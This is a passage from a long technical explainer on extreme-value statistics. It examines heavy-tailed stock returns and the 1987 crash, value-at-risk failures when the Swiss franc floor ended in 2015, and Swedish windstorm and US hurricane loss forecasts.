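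P(X > x) ≈ (1/π) Γ(alpha) sin(π alpha/2) x^(−alpha)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which is close to 1 for these values of alpha. The sine approaches zero as alpha approaches 2, so the heavy tail contains less of the probability. The constant in front of x^(−alpha) is 0.20 for an alpha of 1.5, 0.09 for 1.8 and 0.02 for 1.95. With an alpha of 1.95, fewer than three draws in 10,000 exceed 10. The probability falls faster than x^(−2) in a range between the nearly normal centre and the true tail, and most of the observations that an analyst would call extreme come from this range.

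For a true alpha of 1.8, Weron's Hill estimates were close to the right value only when k was below 50. But the estimates were flat between k = 200 and k = 400, where an analyst would normally read off the answer. For 1.95, no choice of k gave the right value. Even one million draws weren't enough for 1.95, and for 1.8 they gave a good estimate only when the analyst used less than 0.04% of them. A million daily returns would take about 4,000 years to collect, so Weron recommends using returns over much shorter intervals and only the most extreme of them.

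A distribution with a true alpha of 3 would also give estimates near 3, so none of this shows that share returns have an infinite variance. Other evidence counts against the stable theory. If daily returns were independent draws from a stable distribution, monthly returns would have the same shape. Malevergne and colleagues report that returns instead become closer to normal over longer periods, although very slowly. They also cite earlier work in which a stable distribution described returns well only up to about four standard deviations, beyond which the tail fell faster. This could explain both sets of estimates, since Mandelbrot and Fama used the whole distribution and later researchers used only its tail.

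Malevergne and colleagues doubt that the tail is a power law. They compared the power law with the stretched exponential, in which P(X > x) falls like e^(−(x/d)^c) with c below 1. The stretched exponential has a heavier tail than the exponential, but all its moments are finite and its xi is zero. They used 28,415 daily returns of the Dow from 1896 to 2000 and 22,123 five-minute returns of the Nasdaq index. Above a high enough threshold, both distributions fitted the data well, and the tests found no significant difference between them.

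The fitted alpha also kept rising with the threshold in three of the four tails, whereas it would have levelled off if the tails followed a true power law. Malevergne and colleagues conclude that the tails are probably heavier than any stretched exponential but lighter than a power law with a plausible alpha. If so, a power law fitted to ordinary large losses would overestimate how often crashes happen, the opposite of Weron's error. A century of daily prices isn't enough data to determine which error is the real one.

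### A tail index that changed

All the estimates above assume that one tail index describes the whole record. By 1987 the market had changed because large investors had adopted program trading, in which computers trade whole baskets of shares. Some used it for portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to limit losses by selling shares as prices fall. When many investors follow this strategy, an initial decline can trigger large sales that push prices down further.

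Galbraith and Zernov, in *Circuit Breakers and the Tail Index of Equity Returns*, tested whether the tail index had stayed constant. They used 18,443 trading days of the Dow, from October 1928 to March 2002, and 13,129 days of the S&P 500, from January 1950 to the same month. Their rolling test estimates alpha in a window that moves through the record and compares it with the estimate for the full sample:

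Z = (t₀/T) m₀ (alpha_window/alpha_full − 1)²

The window contains t₀ of the T days, and m₀ is the number of large returns used from it. For independent data, a Hill estimate has a relative error of about 1/√m₀, so chance alone produces moderate values when the squared relative difference is multiplied by m₀. The test uses the largest Z over all positions of the window, so the analyst doesn't have to name the date of the change in advance. A second, sequential test compares the estimates before and after each possible date. Galbraith and Zernov adjusted both tests for dependence between returns.

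All ten tests on the full samples rejected a constant tail index at the 1% level. With windows of 15% of the record, the largest Z was 13.9 for the Dow and 3.12 for the S&P 500, against a critical value of 1.90. With windows of 30%, the largest Z was 39.3 for the Dow and 6.71 for the S&P 500, against a critical value of 2.86.

They then estimated alpha for losses in three periods, correcting for bias. They assumed that the bias of the Hill estimate of xi grows in proportion to k, so they calculated the estimate for many values of k, fitted a straight line through the results and extended the line to k = 0. Standard errors are in brackets.

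| Period | Dow | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1950 to December 1984 | 4.91 (0.22) | 4.60 (0.21) |
| January 1985 to October 1988 | 2.65 (0.27) | 3.53 (0.36) |
| November 1988 to March 2002 | 3.78 (0.26) | 4.69 (0.32) |

The middle period begins when portfolio insurance became important and ends with the first circuit breakers, which halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell by 250 points in a day and for another two hours if the fall reached 400 points. If falls of more than 5% had stayed equally common, the lower alpha of the middle period would have made a fall of 20.5% about 24 times as frequent for the Dow and 4.5 times as frequent for the S&P 500.

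The table makes the change look clearer than it is. The middle period has fewer than 1,000 trading days and includes the crash and its aftermath, so its low alpha partly reflects the event it is supposed to explain. An analyst in September 1987 could not have calculated that alpha. The standard errors may also be too small. The Dow's alpha fell by 2.26, more than six standard errors of the difference, but if the standard errors have to be multiplied by the factor of seven from the integrated GARCH simulations, the fall is less than one standard error. The formal tests are stronger evidence because they allow for dependence.

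The timing fits the program trading explanation only roughly. In the rolling tests, the largest values came between April 1986 and October 1987 for the Dow, and between August 1982 and December 1987 for the S&P 500. The sequential tests reached their maximum in the autumn of 1998, a decade after exchanges introduced the circuit breakers. Galbraith and Zernov advise caution about all these dates because such tests locate a change poorly. The tests also cannot distinguish the effect of program trading from the effects of other changes in the 1980s.

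The recovery after 1988 is less certain than the earlier drop. When Galbraith and Zernov tested only the years from 1985 to 2002, both sequential tests and five of the eight rolling tests rejected a constant alpha at the 1% level. The S&P 500's alpha returned to its earlier level, but the Dow's did not. There was also no single new regime after 1988, because the 250-point limit stayed fixed while share prices rose. The limit fell from about 12% of the Dow to less than half of that by the end of 1995. In 1997 the exchange raised the limits to 350 and 550 points.

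LeBaron (2008), in *Robust Properties of Stock Return Tails*, applied the same bias correction to daily share returns from 1926 to 2004 for a small set of individual American companies, and reached a different conclusion. The estimates of alpha were mostly near 3 and generally stable over time. But the companies were unusual in having all survived for 79 years, and LeBaron calculated the standard errors as if returns were independent.

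Both studies may be right. Program traders buy and sell many shares at once, which could make shares fall together more often without changing how often any one of them falls sharply. That would make the tail of the index heavier and leave the tails of single shares largely unchanged. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Filtering out the volatility

The main reply to these problems is to remove the changes in volatility before estimating the tail. McNeil and Frey proposed this in 2000, and Jondeau and Rockinger present it as an alternative to using block maxima. The method has four steps:

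1. Fit a GARCH model to past returns and calculate the volatility for each day.
2. Divide each day's return by that day's volatility. If the model is right, the results (the residuals) are independent and all have the same distribution.
3. Fit the GPD to the largest negative residuals.
4. Multiply the residual loss at the chosen probability by the volatility forecast for tomorrow.

This example uses invented parameters to illustrate the effect in October 1987. Suppose that a is 0.10, b is 0.89 and the long-run volatility is 1% a day, which makes w equal to 0.01. Suppose also that the turbulent week had already raised the volatility for Friday to 1.5%. Friday's loss of 5.25% then gives a variance for Monday of 0.01 + 0.10 × 5.25² + 0.89 × 1.5² = 4.77, and a volatility of 2.2%. Monday's fall of 20.5% is 9.4 times this volatility, compared with 20.5 times the long-run volatility.

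That still has a probability of only about 3 in 10^21 if the shocks are normal. If instead 1% of residuals are below −2.8 and follow a power law with an alpha of 4 beyond that point, the probability of such a crash is about 1 in 13,000 for that Monday and 1 in 290,000 for an average day. The filter would have shown that the risk was more than 20 times its usual level, though it would not have predicted the crash.

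Tests on actual returns support both parts of McNeil and Frey's method, the volatility forecast and the fitted tail. Danielsson and de Vries, in *Value-at-Risk and Extreme Returns*, compared ways of forecasting losses on a portfolio of shares and options. RiskMetrics, J.P. Morgan's method for forecasting volatility, was the most accurate for losses with a probability of 5%. For the rarest losses its forecasts were much too low, and a method that fitted the tail directly did best. McNeil and Frey's method should therefore have the advantages of both. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *How to apply GARCH model in risk management*, confirmed on real data that negative residuals have a heavier tail than the normal distribution even after filtering.

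*GARCH-UGH (2021)* refines the tail fit by applying a bias-corrected Hill estimator to the residuals. This estimator performs reasonably well over a wide range of k, so the choice of threshold matters less than it did for the Danish fire losses.

The method works less well for a sudden crash. According to MSCI's *October's Market Demons* (1998), a summary of Chandrashekaran's article, GARCH forecasts at least partly captured the sharp movements around October 1987, but not the crash itself. A volatility model reacts to large returns after they happen, so it gives less warning of the first bad day than of later ones.

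The filter also depends on a correct volatility model, and share returns make that hard to check. GARCH models fitted to long records often have a + b close to 1. Thomas Mikosch and Cătălin Stărică examined this pattern in *Near-integrated GARCH sequences*, using 9,558 daily returns of the S&P 500 from the mid-1950s to the early 1990s, and concluded that it arises because the process changes over time. A model that assumes fixed parameters treats each lasting change as a shock that fades very slowly. In shorter samples, a + b was not close to 1.

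A change of 0.01 in b can halve alpha. Iglesias and Linton propose estimating alpha from the fitted GARCH parameters, which uses every return and converges faster than the Hill estimator. But the gain in precision depends on the model being right, and in a changing market the method could give a precise estimate of the wrong alpha. Sun and Zhou found that McNeil and Frey's check for heavy-tailed residuals is unreliable when the GARCH model is close to nonstationary, and they propose a formal test to replace it.

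Filtering is well suited to estimating tomorrow's risk, which a bank needs to know to set trading limits. But an exchange that sets circuit breakers, or a pension fund that plans for decades, needs to know how often a 20% fall like the 1987 crash will occur over many years. To calculate that, an analyst must also know how often volatility will be high, which is again hard to estimate from a short record of a changing market.

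A volatility forecast can be especially misleading when something other than the market keeps prices steady. If a central bank holds an exchange rate fixed, past returns are small, so the model forecasts low volatility even if the rate would move sharply once the policy ended.

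## The Swiss franc in January 2015: calm data under a currency ceiling

From 6 September 2011 to 15 January 2015, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) refused to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, which put a ceiling on the franc. When the SNB dropped the policy without warning, the franc rose by about 16% against the euro in a day. The franc had hardly moved beforehand, unlike share prices before the 1987 crash, which had fallen sharply in the preceding week.

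The policy was a response to the euro debt crisis, when investors bought francs as a safe haven. The euro fell from more than 1.67 francs in October 2007 to a record low of 1.0070 on 9 August 2011, according to *Currency target zone modeling* (Lera and Sornette, 2015). It then recovered by almost 20% within weeks (*Multi-scale Representation of High Frequency Market Liquidity*, 2014). On 6 September the SNB promised to buy unlimited foreign currency to defend the floor, and the franc immediately lost about 8% (Reuters, *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc*, 2011).

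### How the floor calmed the data

Lera and Sornette measured what the floor did to the exchange rate. They took its value every 10 seconds, sorted the values into 100 bins by level and calculated the typical size of the next change in each bin. Volatility closely followed the formula

volatility = beta √(s − s₀)

where s is the logarithm of the exchange rate, s₀ is the logarithm of 1.20 and beta is a constant. At 1.201 francs per euro, this gives about a sixth of the volatility at 1.24. In data from 2005 to 2010, volatility had been roughly the same over a wide range of exchange rates.

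The square root comes from Paul Krugman's 1991 exchange-rate model. Traders expect the central bank to buy euros at the floor, so bad news for the euro moves the rate less and less as it nears the floor. If v is the outside pressure on the rate and v₀ is the pressure at which the rate reaches 1.20, then s − s₀ is proportional to (v − v₀)² near the floor. The effect of a small change in v on s is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to v − v₀ and therefore to √(s − s₀).

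The exchange rate therefore moved least when the euro was closest to the floor, which was also when the SNB had to buy the most euros. Shocks that would have moved the rate increased the bank's reserves instead. From 6 to 14 January 2015, the exchange rate never changed by more than 0.02% in a day.

### Six forecasts for 15 January

Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, tested six methods that banks use and regulators approve. Each method used the last 1,000 daily exchange rates to forecast the loss on 1,000 euros when the euro falls against the franc. The main forecast was the 1% one-day value-at-risk, which is the loss an investor should expect to exceed on one day in 100.

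Historical simulation takes the 1% loss directly from the list of past losses. The moving average assumes a normal distribution and gives every day in the window equal weight, while the exponentially weighted version gives recent days more weight. Two GARCH models, one with normal shocks and one with heavier-tailed Student's t shocks, also adjust to recent returns. The extreme-value method fits a power law to the largest losses.

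The table uses figures from the article's companion page, also titled *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*. The middle column shows how often a fall as large as the one on 15 January would be expected under each model.

| Model | 1% loss forecast for 15 January (euros) | Return period of the fall (years) | 1% loss forecast for 19 January (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 14.04 | none | 14.90 |
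| Moving average | 11.42 | about 3 × 10^217 | 16.19 |
| Exponentially weighted | 1.59 | too long to compute | 89.36 |
| GARCH, normal shocks | 1.71 | too long to compute | 123.48 |
| GARCH, Student's t shocks | 2.10 | 13.9 million | 218.01 |
| Extreme value | 13.90 | 109 | 15.89 |

The official daily rate fell from 1.201 to 1.028 francs per euro, a logarithmic return of −15.55%. Measured this way, the loss on 1,000 euros was about 155 euros, 11 times the extreme-value forecast and nearly 100 times the exponentially weighted one. Historical simulation gives no return period because it can't assign a probability to a loss larger than any in its window.

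For the GARCH model with Student's t shocks, the article gives 2.1 million years and the companion page 13.9 million. The event is practically impossible by either figure, but the gap between them is a sign of how unreliable such numbers are. The model's fit was also unstable. In three successive forecasts at the end of December 2012, its 1% loss was 5.70, then 9.43, then 5.21 euros, although the exchange rate had hardly moved.

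### Why 109 years looked reasonable

Danielsson called the extreme-value result "somewhat reasonable". It follows from extending a power law from the 1% loss, V:

P(loss > x) = 0.01 (x/V)^(−alpha)

The companion page gives the average loss on days when the loss exceeds V, but not alpha. For a power law, this average is V multiplied by alpha/(alpha − 1). The day before the event, it was 24.41 euros, or 1.76 times V, so alpha was about 2.3. The probability of a 155-euro loss is then about 3.7 in 100,000 per day, or once in 109 years at 250 trading days a year.

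Danielsson repeated the calculation with two other windows. The dates below are approximate and assume about 256 published rates a year.

| Window | Start | Includes summer 2011? | 1% loss (euros) | Implied alpha | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days to January 2015 | February 2011 | yes | 13.90 | 2.3 | 109 |
| 1,000 days to December 2012 | early 2009 | yes | 15.68 | 3.9 | 2,790 |
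| 500 days to January 2015 | early 2013 | no | 6.38 | 2.9 | 4,880 |

Danielsson wrote that these alternatives did not materially change the results. This is a fair judgment of the six methods, since every return period is long, but the return period from the best method varies by a factor of 45.

The 500-day window contains only days under the floor, so its 1% loss is less than half as large as in the other two windows. The 1,000-day window did better on the eve of the event because it includes the turmoil of summer 2011. That turmoil can't explain the gap between 109 and 2,790 years, because the windows that produced those two figures both include it. Their ten largest losses are also about the same size, averaging 20.33 and 20.71 euros.

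The difference probably comes from the losses just below the top ten. The floor was in force for about 86% of the window that ends in 2015, compared with about a third of the window that ends in 2012. More calm days mean fewer moderately large losses, so the extremes of 2011 stand out more and the fitted tail looks heavier. If the fit used the 50 largest losses, for example, the threshold would be about 7.0 euros in the window ending in 2015 and 10.3 euros in the one ending in 2012.

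The figure of 109 years thus came from fitting one tail to two regimes, a few turbulent months and more than three calm years. It did not account for the chance that the SNB would abandon its policy. By the autumn of 2015, a 1,000-day window would no longer have included the summer of 2011, and the same method would probably have given a return period of thousands of years, as it did with a 500-day window. Tests for a changing tail index, like those on American share prices, might have detected the calm but not its cause.

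The loss tail also left out one of the most informative days, when the SNB introduced the floor, because euro holders gained that day. According to *Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options* (2026), the euro rose from about 1.11 to above 1.20 francs, which showed that an SNB announcement could move the exchange rate by 8% in a day.

The companion page's forecasts for 19 January, after the jump, imply a return period of about 40 years with the 1,000-day window and about 28 years with the 500-day window. The 500-day estimate had been 4,880 years two trading days earlier.

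Before the event, a central bank economist had recommended using longer records. Abildgren (2013) studied ten European exchange-rate pairs over 273 years and warned that short samples can seriously understate both the probability and the size of extreme changes. But a longer record of the franc alone would still mix periods with different policies, so an analyst would have to decide which periods resembled the present.

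### Perceived and actual risk

Danielsson attributes the failure to the difference between perceived risk, which a model forecasts from past prices, and actual risk, the underlying danger that nobody can observe directly. Danielsson's example in *Perceived and actual risk* (2022) is a price bubble, in which the two are negatively correlated because perceived risk is low while the bubble grows and actual risk builds up.

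The franc followed a similar pattern. While the floor held, a gap could open between 1.20 francs per euro and the rate the market would have set. The forecasts rose only after the gap had closed.

The exponentially weighted model shows how this happens. It updates the volatility s from each day's return r:

s² (new) = 0.94 s² (old) + 0.06 r²

A return loses half its weight in about 11 trading days, so by January 2015 the returns from the summer of 2011 had practically no effect on the model's volatility, which had fallen to 0.07% a day. One return of −15.55% then raised it to at least √0.06 × 15.55%, or 3.8%. Under a normal distribution, the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded is 2.33 times the volatility, or 89 euros on a position of 1,000 euros. The GARCH models reacted even more strongly. With Student's t shocks, the forecast was a 1% chance of losing at least 218 euros in a day, more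 than the loss on 15 January.

Danielsson argues that the jump revealed nothing about future risk, because the gap it closed was then gone. This slightly overstates the case, since a floating currency moves more than a capped one, and the euro fell another 1.49% on 16 January. *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015* (Funke, Loermann and Moessner, 2017) also found that option prices implied a much wider range of future exchange rates than before. Some increase in the forecasts was therefore justified, though hardly one from 2 to 218 euros. The slower models came closer to a sensible figure mainly because they respond slowly to new data and so gave the jump little weight, which is also why they were still affected by data from 2011.

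### Can a risk model forecast a central bank?

A defender of the models could object that they were never meant to predict a policy decision. Three SNB officials chose when to end the minimum exchange rate, and they had reasons to keep the date secret. Three days before it ended, one of them, vice-chairman Jean-Pierre Danthine, said it "must remain the cornerstone" of Swiss monetary policy. No statistical analysis of daily returns could have revealed what they would decide.

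The objection is correct, but it concedes that the models' return periods applied only while the floor lasted. The full probability of a large fall on a given day has two parts:

P(fall) = P(floor stays) · P(fall if it stays) + P(floor ends) · P(fall if it ends)

Returns recorded while the floor was in place only help to estimate the probability of a fall if the floor stays, which was close to zero for a fall of 15%. Nearly all the risk came from the possibility that the floor would be removed, and an analyst needed other evidence to estimate that risk.

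One source was the cost of the policy. Danielsson thought that increasingly costly interventions had made it "somewhat likely" that the SNB would give up. But the yearly totals did not rise steadily. MarketPulse reports that the SNB bought 188 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in 2012, none in 2013 and 25.8 billion in 2014. The floor had held through its most expensive year, so high costs alone did not show that the SNB was about to abandon it.

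The cost of defending the floor rose again shortly before the SNB abandoned it. The SNB resumed its purchases in December 2014, and its reserves rose from 462.7 billion francs in November to a record 495.1 billion in December, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Interventions Boost Currency Reserves to Record High*. Fritz Zurbrügg of the SNB's governing board later told a newspaper that defending the floor would have cost about 100 billion francs in January alone, more than half the total for 2012, The Local reported. The reserve figures were public before 15 January, but the estimate for January was not. In March, Zurbrügg (2015) said in *After the minimum exchange rate* that diverging monetary policies abroad had made the floor unsustainable.

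Option prices provided a second way to estimate the risk. A put option with a strike price below 1.20 pays out only if the euro falls below the floor, so it would have been worthless if traders had fully trusted the SNB. Jermann (2016), in *Financial Markets’ Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor*, estimated from option prices that the chance of the floor lasting another three months peaked at 95% in August 2014 and was around 80% in the final months. An 80% chance over three months implies about a 1 in 280 chance of the floor ending on any given trading day. Even if only one exit in ten led to a 15% fall, such a fall would have a return period of about 11 years, a tenth of the best figure from the returns.

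This calculation is rough because option prices reflect traders' aversion to risk as well as their expectations. Other studies reached different probabilities. Hertrich and Zimmermann (2015), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, put the chance of a break within three months at nearly 50% from the autumn of 2014, and Funke and colleagues found 45% to 50% from December. Funke and colleagues' figures may partly reflect their method. They calculated the probability that the exchange rate would be below 1.20 at a future date, which is about half for any roughly symmetrical distribution centred on 1.20. Their probabilities also rose almost in a straight line as the euro approached the floor.

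The size of the fall was harder to foresee than the possibility of a break. Hertrich and Zimmermann's model implied that the SNB might lower the floor to about 1.15, a drop of only 4%. Jermann estimated that without the policy the euro would have been worth as little as one franc in 2012, but would usually have been close to 1.20 after that year, with a wider gap only in the last two months. The record low of 1.0070 from August 2011 was a better guide, though an analyst in 2014 had good reason to consider it outdated.

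*SNB's Danthine*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that Danthine later called it "narrow-minded" to say that the surge had been impossible to predict. His view is reasonable about whether the floor would end, but much less so about when, given what he had said on 12 January.

The objection also leaves regulators with a problem, because bank capital rules, which were part of Danielsson's complaint, require banks to measure trading risk with methods like these. If the methods can't cover a change of policy, banks need a separate allowance for it whenever they hold a pegged currency. *VAR limits*, also from Risk.net, reports that no value-at-risk method would have prepared a bank for 15 January, though banks said their other defences were adequate. Business Insider reported that Deutsche Bank, Citigroup and Barclays lost a combined $400 million on currency trading.

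To set such an allowance, an analyst could collect past currency pegs that broke and record how far each currency moved, much as hydrologists with a short record borrow data from similar rivers. Danielsson thought the franc's jump held a useful lesson about currencies that were still pegged.

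## Windstorm losses: a forecast tested by later storms

The amount of property that storm insurers cover and the cost of repairing it rise over the years, which is a slower change than the sudden end of a currency floor. Storm insurers' records also offer a rare test of a published tail estimate, because two Swedish statisticians fitted the GPD to an insurer's storm losses in the 1990s and a far larger loss followed in January 2005.

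### The Swedish forecast and the storm Gudrun

*Extreme value statistics and wind storm losses* (Rootzén and Tajvidi, 1997) analysed the storm claims of Länsförsäkringar, a Swedish insurance group. The group's actuary explained the results to other insurers in *On predicting the next very severe wind storm loss* (Pramsten, 1997). The data were 46 storm losses from 1982 to 1993, adjusted for inflation and for changes in the insured property. About 3.8 storms a year exceeded the threshold of 0.9 million kronor. The fitted xi was 0.71 and the scale was 3.87 million kronor.

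With lambda storms a year above the threshold, the link between the GPD and the GEV gives the distribution of the largest loss M in the next T years:

P(M > x) = 1 − exp{−lambda T [1 + xi (x − u)/sigma]^(−1/xi)}

The table gives the resulting forecasts in millions of kronor.

| Chance of a larger loss | Next year | Next 5 years | Next 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 215 | 473 |
| 1% | 366 | 1,149 | 2,497 |

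The largest loss on record, from January 1993, was 136 million kronor, three times the second largest. Pramsten put the chance of a new record within a year at 3.9%, and the chance of a loss above 850 million, where the group's reinsurance ended, at 0.3%.

Gudrun struck northern Europe on 7 to 9 January 2005. It killed at least 17 people and cut power to around 500,000 homes, according to Guy Carpenter's *Windstorm Erwin / Gudrun* (2005). It cost Länsförsäkringar 2,912 million kronor, 21 times the old record. Under the forecast, a loss that large had less than a 1% chance of occurring in 15 years. Under the fitted formula, it has a return period of about 1,800 years.

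The 1,800-year return period comes from comparing a loss in 2005 kronor with a fit to older prices and a different portfolio. If changes in prices and insured property had together doubled the cost of a given storm, the return period would be about 690 years. The uncertainty in xi matters more. With 46 losses, the standard error of xi is about 0.25, and raising xi by that much, to 0.96, cuts the return period to between 250 and 300 years, depending on how far the fitted scale falls as xi rises.

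Pramsten had warned that the forecasts could be too low. In simulations with 46 losses, the typical estimate of a high loss level was 10 to 15% below the true value, and a quarter of the estimates were less than 55 to 70% of it. Standard confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Pramsten therefore advised managers to plan for larger losses than those in the table.

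The forecast was more useful for estimating how far losses would exceed the reinsurance limit. It gave a loss above the 850 million limit an even chance of exceeding it by more than 548 million, and about an 18% chance of being as large as Gudrun. Pramsten noted that new records elsewhere had also been far above the old ones. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 cost three times as much as the previous American record, and Typhoon Mireille in 1991 cost at least six times as much as the previous Japanese one.

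### What the refit changed

Erik Brodin and Rootzén returned to the insurer's claims in *Univariate and Bivariate GPD Methods for Predicting Extreme Wind Storm Losses* (2009), using data on about 80 storms from 1982 to 2005. In this data set, the loss from Gudrun was only four times as large as the second-largest loss, presumably because the data included storms after 1993 and expressed every loss in 2005 prices.

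The analysts kept the GPD after the refit. In a talk on the work, *Multivariate GPD & mixtures*, Rootzén described the new fits as good and their prediction intervals as credible. Rootzén explained that a forecast like the one from 1994 is too narrow because it treats the fitted parameters as exact, as the best fits to Venezuela's rainfall did. For the refit, the analysts used a bootstrap to allow for errors in the parameters.

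Forests accounted for 72% of the Gudrun loss. Brodin and Rootzén therefore also modelled forest and building losses jointly, including a storm if either loss was large. The joint model gave lower risk estimates except in extreme cases, and they thought it described the uncertainty most realistically. They concluded that companies should develop systematic ways of thinking about disasters they have "not yet seen".

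Yet Rootzén mentions two earlier storms in Sweden, in 1902 and 1969, that were probably comparable to Gudrun. Three such storms in little more than a century suggest a return period of decades. As on the Ahr, the insurer's data didn't go back far enough to include the earlier events.

*Extreme value modelling of storm damage in Swedish forests* (Bengtsson and Nilsson, 2007) used a longer record of damaged timber, from 1965 to 2007, and fitted the GPD to 37 storms that each damaged more than 0.1 million cubic metres. The estimated xi was 1.00, and the estimated return period for Gudrun, which damaged about 70 million cubic metres, was about 80 years. The data included Gudrun, so this was not a forecast. The estimate was also very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for xi ran from 0.43 to 1.57, and if the scale stays fixed, those two values give return periods of about 2,900 and 22 years.

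### Adjusting past losses to present conditions

Losses from different decades are not draws from one distribution, even if the storms are. A storm that repeats the path of an old one will usually cost more because it hits more property at higher prices. Analysts therefore convert each past loss into an estimate of what the same storm would cost today:

adjusted loss = loss × (prices now / prices then) × (exposure now / exposure then)

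Exposure is the amount of property at risk. For the Swedish claims, Rootzén's *Multivariate Peaks over Thresholds modelling* describes a price index for building costs and a "simplistic" correction based on the number of policies. Bengtsson and Nilsson scaled timber damage by the total volume of Swedish forest, which grew by about 70% between 1926 and 2000. The usual method for American hurricanes comes from Pielke and Landsea's *Normalized Hurricane Damages in the United States* (1998). It adjusts damage figures for inflation, population and individual wealth, according to *Predictability of hurricane activity and impacts* (Willoughby, Gonzales and Hergert, 2010).

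The adjustment changes xi because old losses get larger factors than recent ones. Take the five losses from the first worked example, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 80, with a threshold of 10 and a Hill estimate of 0.89. Suppose the 80 is from this year and the others date from when the insurer had half as much property. The four old losses become 24, 30, 40 and 60, and the threshold has to rise to 20 because the old record omits losses that would be below 20 after adjustment. The estimate falls to 0.75. If the 80 is the old loss and the others are recent, it becomes 160 and the estimate rises to 1.03, provided no smaller old loss crosses the threshold.

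In the Swedish forests the largest loss, from the storm Gudrun, was recent, so the adjustment made it less exceptional. Gudrun's damage was 3.4 times that of the second-worst storm before the adjustment and 2.6 times afterwards.

An analyst who ignores growth will also underestimate how often large losses occur now. If a larger portfolio multiplies every loss by c, the probability of exceeding a given high level rises by a factor of about c^alpha. At the Swedish alpha of 1.4, doubling every loss makes exceeding that level about 2.6 times as likely. In practice growth may raise the probability less, because new policies can be in places that a given storm misses. Brodin and Rootzén's forecasts changed little when they assumed that the insurer had 20% or 50% more forest.

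The correction can be wrong. Counting policies does not capture changes in the value of each property, and a forest with more spruce may suffer more damage from the same wind. Adjusting for population and wealth leaves out stricter building codes, which make new houses less vulnerable. No factor can restore a loss that nobody recorded properly. Written reports describe massive damage from the Swedish storm of 1902, but the official figure is only 0.15 million cubic metres. Pielke's *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (2009) identifies six hurricanes that struck the United States before 1940 but had no recorded damage.

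After adjustment, American hurricane damage shows no trend since 1900. Pielke's totals for four successive 27-year periods were 296, 296, 205 and 349 billion dollars. But a few storms dominate each total, so a moderate trend would be hard to detect. Stronger buildings could also hide an increase in dangerous storms.

### Raising hurricane rates for 2006 to 2010

After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 caused more than $80 billion of insured losses, the companies that supply risk models to insurers tried to anticipate changes in hurricane activity. The Atlantic had been unusually warm since 1995, and more hurricanes had formed. Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*, argued that if current activity differs from the historical average, a model must specify the period it covers. They chose the next five years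 because few business uses of the models extend further ahead.

Their company, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), had asked four scientists in October 2005 how many hurricanes to expect. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) reports that RMS averaged their answers and raised its forecast of major hurricanes striking the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year. RMS expected average yearly losses to rise by 40% in the Gulf states, Florida and the Southeast, and by 25 to 30% further north, according to Insurance Journal (2006). RMS's two main competitors, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, introduced similar models.

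Karen Clark, a consultant who had founded AIR, tracked the results in the actuarial newsletter Risk Management (2009) and in later reports. She applied each company's percentage increase to a long-term average of $10 billion a year. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* gives the totals for all five years.

| Model | Increase over long-term average | Insured losses, 2006–2010 (billion dollars) |
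|---|---|---|
| AIR | 40%, then 16% from 2007 | 60.4 |
| EQECAT | 35 to 37% | 68.2 |
| RMS | 40%, then 25% from 2009 | 67.2 |
| Long-term average | none | 50 |
| Actual | | 15.2 |

The modellers replied that their rates were averages, not predictions for one period. EQECAT's David Smith told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that the starting year was critical, because losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion from 2004 to 2010. Including 2004 and 2005 makes the test unfair, because the modellers raised their rates in response to those years' losses. But Smith was right that five years of losses are weak evidence. Adjusted hurricane damage has a mean of $11.3 billion a year and a median of $1.2 billion, so a five-year total below the average is not unusual.

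The number of hurricanes is a better test because it varies less. Pielke gives the RMS forecast as 2.1 landfalls a year and the long-term average as 1.5. Four hurricanes struck in the five years. If hurricanes arrive independently, the chance of four or fewer is about 2% at the forecast rate and 13% at the long-term rate. RMS also forecast 0.9 major hurricanes a year, and none struck. The chance of none was about 1% at the forecast rate and 5% at the long-term rate of 0.6. The period was quiet by either standard, but the results fit the long-term rates better.

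Distinguishing the two rates reliably would take about 20 years, four times as long as the forecast period. Over n years the expected difference is 0.6n hurricanes and the standard deviation of the count is about √(1.8n), so the difference reaches two standard deviations when n is about 20. Pielke adds that with many competing forecasts, some will beat the historical average by luck. One set of 20 models gave rates from 8% below the average to 43% above it.

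The Atlantic did change, but this did not lead directly to damage on land. From 2006 to 2008, 19 hurricanes formed, slightly more than average, and four reached the United States, slightly fewer than average. AIR Worldwide's *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk* (2015) says that unusual Atlantic temperatures explain less than 1% of the variation in American landfalls, while the winds that steer storms explain about 80% of the variation in their tracks. AIR had stopped forecasting ocean temperatures in 2007 and later called the rush to raise rates an "overreaction", though it had a commercial interest in criticising competitors who kept making such forecasts.

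The higher rates affected insurance prices well before anyone could check them. St. John reports that the rating agency A.M. Best adopted the RMS model for its solvency tests, which implied that insurers needed another $82 billion. RMS withdrew the model from Florida's review in 2007 after learning that the state's experts planned to reject it. Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007) names Georgia as the only other state to reject such models.

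In 2008 RMS asked seven experts to rank 39 climate models, and the forecast of major hurricanes fell from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. Pielke, who took part, later ranked the models with a random number generator and got nearly the same result. According to a broker quoted by St. John, many insurers that had quickly adopted the higher rates disregarded the reduction.

### How physical catastrophe models work

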